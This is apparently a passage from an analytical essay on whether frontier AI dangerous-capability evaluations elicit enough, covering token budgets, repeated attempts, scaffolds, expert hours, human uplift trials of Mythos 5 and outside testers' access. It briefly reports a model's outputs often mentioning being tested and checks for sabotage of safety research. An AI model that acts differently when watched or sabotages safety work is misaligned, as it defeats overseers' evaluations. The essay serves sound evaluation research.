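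On those three benchmarks, short runs did worse than one long run until the total budget was close to its maximum, because each short run ended before the model had made enough progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, ten short runs did better than one long run only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from restarting. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

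Ten attempts per task don't necessarily elicit more of a model's capabilities than one. If the attempts are short, the developer may miss tasks that the model would have solved in a single long attempt. An attacker may be able to make ten long attempts, so a developer testing a model near a threshold should do the same.

HealthBench also shows why a flat curve needs careful reading, because longer runs added almost nothing but restarting added 28 points. Some of that gain may come from grading errors. McFadyen and colleagues found large errors in the automatic marks, about as often upward as downward, and argue that they cancel out on average. But pass@k counts a success if any of ten attempts gets a high enough mark, which favours attempts that the grader marked too generously. Restarting probably does help, but the real gain could be well below 28 points.

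Feedback during a run can also raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Hackers get similar feedback when they run an exploit and see whether it works. Someone developing a pathogen may wait weeks for a laboratory result, so a biology test that immediately told the model whether its answers were right would overstate what that person could do with the model's help.

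### Cost, saturated tests and new methods

Long runs become expensive when testers need many of them. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. A hundred attempts at each would lower the 95 percent limit on *p* to 3 percent for tasks that the model never solves, and would cost about $71,000, which a frontier developer can afford. The 24-hour protein-design project had a budget of $10,000 per run, so a hundred attempts would cost up to $1 million and be much harder to fund.

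Testers can choose a budget using cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed and AISI describes. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point gives the most successes for the money. This helps predict what a criminal watching costs would do, but it is a poor place to stop when testing for CB-2 because a state might keep paying well beyond it.

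AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, but considers it an open question whether this is possible.

When a model nears the top score on a test, its curve flattens even if it could still improve on harder tasks. A model that already scores 98 percent, for example, can gain at most 2 points. The flat curve therefore doesn't show whether the model is close to a higher threshold. This is a particular problem in biology, where models have reached the top of many benchmarks. The evidence of rising curves also comes mainly from hacking, software and mathematics, where an agent can check its own work. AISI thinks gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, slow or unreliable, as it is in much laboratory science. The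 HealthBench results fit that pattern, but answering medical questions is very different from planning a weapons project.

Even on a test with plenty of room to improve, success rates can level off as agents get more tokens, then jump when someone finds a better method. *AgentXploit* (2026) reports an example from tests of finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded on 38.4 percent of tasks with its default token limit, 45.8 percent with four times as many tokens, and only 46.3 percent with the same limit as the AgentXploit system. That system, which divides the work between an analyst and an exploiter, reached 59.3 percent. A tester who saw only the Codex results might reasonably have concluded that Codex was near its ceiling.

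A flat curve may be all the evidence the developer needs about an attacker who only reruns a public agent with a bigger budget. But if the attacker can build something like AgentXploit, the developer also has to show that its own staff looked hard for better methods.

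## How many expert hours stand behind a low score?

Critics who ask for expert hours may mean the time skilled people need to do the task or the time they spent trying to get the model to do it well. Both affect how much a low score proves. Suppose a model fails a task that takes a virologist three weeks, after one engineer spent an afternoon on the prompts. The failure is unsurprising for such a long task, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability because so little time went into the prompts.

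### How long people need for the same work

Readers can learn little from a report that a model scored below human experts unless they know how long the experts had. On METR's RE-Bench in 2024, agents did better than people at first but fell behind when both had more time. *PaperBench* (2025) found the same pattern when it tested how well OpenAI's o1 and eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning could replicate published AI research. In a run extended to 36 hours, o1 led at first, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. The people scored low in the first few hours, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper they had to replicate.

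In this comparison, o1 was ahead of the experts at ten hours but behind them at 36, so a developer's conclusion would have depended on when it stopped. The longer comparison is more like a weapons project, which takes months. But an attacker could let the model do the first day's work and then take over, so a model that falls behind later may still save a lot of time.

Developers also need to define what counts as an expert hour. *PaperBench* counted the time when a participant's computer ran experiments overnight, so 24 hours of work could include far fewer hours of human attention.

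METR's time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take humans, and the timed tasks are becoming too short to measure newer models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Timing people on much longer tasks is expensive. At $100 an hour, paying eight specialists for 70 working days each would cost about $450,000 for a single task.

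One of Anthropic's thresholds is a 300-fold speedup of code for graphics processors, which it equates with 40 hours of expert work. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model reached 427-fold with a novel scaffold, more than twice its result in Anthropic's standard set-up. The standard result must therefore have been below 214-fold, so if Anthropic had tried only that set-up, it could have reported that the model fell short of 40 hours of expert work. To judge whether an attacker could have made the same improvement, readers would need to know how long the novel scaffold took to build.

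### Matching an attacker's labour and skill

Redwood Research's comparison of 100 contractors with lone-wolf terrorists concerns this second kind of expert hour. If the testers have at least as much time and skill as the attacker, and the same tools and information, they will probably find whatever the attacker would find.

Ten chemists testing a model full-time for a month put in about 1,600 hours. A lone attacker who works ten hours a week puts in about 500 hours a year, so the testers work about three times as many hours. Their advantage may disappear if the attacker is a better chemist than any of them. A state programme with 50 full-time specialists puts in about 100,000 hours a year, roughly 60 times as many as the testers.

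The argument fails against a whole community that keeps improving its methods. Redwood Research says that a developer probably can't assemble a team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". An attacker with only 500 hours can start from the best public scaffold and use what thousands of researchers and hobbyists have published. A comparison that favoured the testers at the time of testing may therefore no longer hold a year later, even if the attacker is no more skilled and the model's weights are the same.

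Redwood Research proposes forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods change, so that testers only have to match what attackers can do at the time.

How well this works depends on how often the developer tests. If a developer tests every six months and someone publishes a much better scaffold a week after a test, attackers can use it for nearly six months before the next test. The developer needs either a safety margin large enough to cover what such a scaffold might add or a new test as soon as one appears.

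### The human trials of Mythos 5

Anthropic ran three exercises in which skilled people worked with Mythos 5 on long scientific problems. Two were about weapons, and the third was about protecting rice from an engineered fungus.

| Exercise | People using the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three: a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models | None described | Teams reported moderate to high help on most steps; every plan had critical gaps |
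| Novel chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists working independently | Three chemists with only the internet | Mostly moderate help; Anthropic reports a significant advantage over the internet group |
| Rice protection | Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | Three pairs with plant-disease specialists against three with general microbiologists | Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs |

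In the rice exercise, each pair had 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the resulting plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, the average is 580 hours, or about 36 times as long as the pairs took. If the graders meant one person's working days, it is fairer to compare the 580 hours with the pair's combined 32 hours, which gives a ratio of about 18.

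Either ratio suggests a very large saving, but nobody checked the estimate by producing such a plan without AI. The graders judged finished documents, and it's easy to misjudge how long someone else's work would have taken. The exercise also covered only planning, so the 72.5 days exclude the laboratory work that would show whether a plan was any good.

Anthropic takes the result as a sign that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". Two of the specialists were world-leading experts on the rice disease or its fungus, which makes the result more striking. But there were only six pairs, and if all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. All six pairs also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

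For these reasons, the exercise doesn't prove that Mythos 5 can replace specialists. It still counts as a warning, because a developer that claims a model is below CB-2 has to show that the model can't replace specialists.

The chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with a control group of only three, who had the internet but not the model. That makes 21 possible pairings, and the chemist with the model would have to do better in at least 19 of them for a standard one-sided rank test to reach the usual 5 percent level. Anthropic calls the advantage significant but doesn't publish the individual scores, so readers can't tell whether it would pass such a test. Each score in the control group also counts for a third of that group's average, so one unusually weak chemist could produce much of the difference.

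The five biology teams provide the result most favourable to Anthropic, since scrutiny revealed critical gaps in all their plans. But by the same calculation as for a model's repeated attempts, five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 percent. That figure also assumes the teams were independent, which they may not have been, since all five chose the same class of agent. Anthropic gives no time limit for this trial or the chemistry one, so it's unclear whether another week would have closed the gaps.

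The exercises are more useful as elicitation than as statistics, because a handful of skilled people can show that the model is able to do something even if they are too few to measure how often it would. The 12 people in the rice exercise spent a total of 192 hours on it. Anthropic's red-teamers, including an outside panel from Deloitte, added an unstated number. The hypothetical state programme would match the 192 hours in half a day. A lone attacker working ten hours a week would match them in less than five months, though he would probably lack the skills of a biologist and a language-model expert.

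### What more expertise drew out

Mythos 5 was more useful to the chemistry testers when they had more expertise and put more work into elicitation. This suggests that its usefulness was still rising at the highest level of skilled effort they reached. Anthropic publishes no figures that would let readers estimate how steeply it was rising.

Some of the weaknesses that testers found may also come from poor elicitation. Anthropic expects that with better prompting and scaffolding, the model would invent citations and data less often and forget fewer constraints during long sessions. It does not say the same of weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, the two limitations it mainly relies on to place the model below CB-2.

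Anthropic adds that getting the best scientific work from a model takes substantial expertise in both science and language models and, often, repeated attempts. It discounts impressive test results partly because performance drops quickly when the user steers the model badly. This reasoning is sound for most users, but the well-resourced team imagined in CB-2 could hire both kinds of expert, as Anthropic did for the rice exercise.

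Anthropic ran no human trials of Opus 5 because it judged Mythos 5 to be stronger. It also ran no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons. If Opus 5, like Mythos 5, helps skilled users more, automated tests alone could miss much of what an expert would get from it. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests may not capture how models perform in real research.

Anthropic surveyed its staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, either already or with further work on elicitation. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, 11 of the 16 respondents thought this unlikely even after three months of better elicitation and scaffolding. Three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought the model could already do it.

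Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It says they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported a final count of zero out of 16. thezvi suspects that the follow-up reminded them how much depended on their answer. He also objects that the survey asked only whether replacement was more likely than not, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40 percent would all have answered no.

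The survey is still unusual in asking what a stated amount of elicitation would add. Having a few engineers spend the three months improving the scaffold would have been a more direct test, but slow and expensive.

### How long outside testers had

Outside testers often get much less time than that. AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which thezvi considers enough only for limited automated tests. He also understands that AISI spent about ten hours manually testing OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told Anthropic that it hadn't had enough time to reach a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

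The AISI results that thezvi discusses, like Apollo's work, concern the model's behavior, including whether it would sabotage safety research, so they are little help in judging how well testers could measure dangerous skills in three days. But a three-day limit would matter for measuring skills too, because testers have to finish a run before they can learn from its failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's Zero Energy network took over 15 hours. Testers can run many such attacks at once, but in three days they could complete only about three rounds of running the model, reading what went wrong and improving the scaffold.

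METR had longer to test Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. It had API access over ten business days and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found a moderate improvement over Fable 5.1 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

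Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design, which was involved in the rice exercise, as outside testers. Their involvement does not by itself confirm every inability claim in the system card. METR says its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Better access can partly make up for a shortage of time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. The guide lets testers build on the work of OpenAI's engineers, and the reasoning can help them see why a run failed. METR did the evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

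*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes a longer investigation in which METR staff spent months with deep access to Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. thezvi writes that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the Opus 5.5 system card had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier.

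The months of access don't fully explain the higher figure, since the investigation also included newer internal models that the public can't use. But ten days of running tasks on one model could not have produced the same evidence. Outsiders can't check all of that evidence, because the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

### Who reports the hours

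In its account of the Mythos 5 biology tests, Anthropic reports the participants' hours for the rice exercise and time limits for several automated tests. It doesn't report how long staff spent on the prompts, tools and scaffolds, either there or in its biology account for Opus 5.

Such figures appear to have been rare in earlier reports too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and early 2025. Only seven specified the resources available to the evaluators, such as computing power, time or level of access to the model, and all seven were rated as giving minimal information on this point.

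Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an audit card, a structured account of who did the testing, how, and under what constraints. Evaluators would state how much time, computing power and funding they had, and whether they could test the model without its safeguards. Of the 21 governance frameworks reviewed, only two called for reporting the resources and access given to evaluators. None of the six AI company policies in the review did.

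Staufer and colleagues consulted ten people who work on evaluations or related policy. Several said that the time needed for testing often conflicts with commercial pressure to release quickly, and that they would welcome standard timeframes. One said time is hard to measure when the work is chaotic. Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reporting takes effort away from testing, especially in small organisations.

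An audit card that reports total hours is more informative if it also states who worked them and what they achieved. A team with three weeks, for example, might lose two of them to broken software. Suppose three engineers spend 200 hours improving a scaffold. The first 100 hours raise the model's score from 20 to 35 percent, and the next 100 raise it to 36. These scores form an elicitation scaling curve, with staff time as the measure of effort, and suggest that the same team would gain little by continuing. A report of 1,000 hours with no intermediate scores would sound more impressive, but readers couldn't tell whether the score was still rising when the work stopped.

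Staff hours will also become a worse measure of effort as models do more of the prompt writing and scaffold fixing. A developer could try many more approaches than last year in fewer staff hours. It would also need to report the computing power used for automated elicitation, and to assume that a well-funded attacker could automate the same work.
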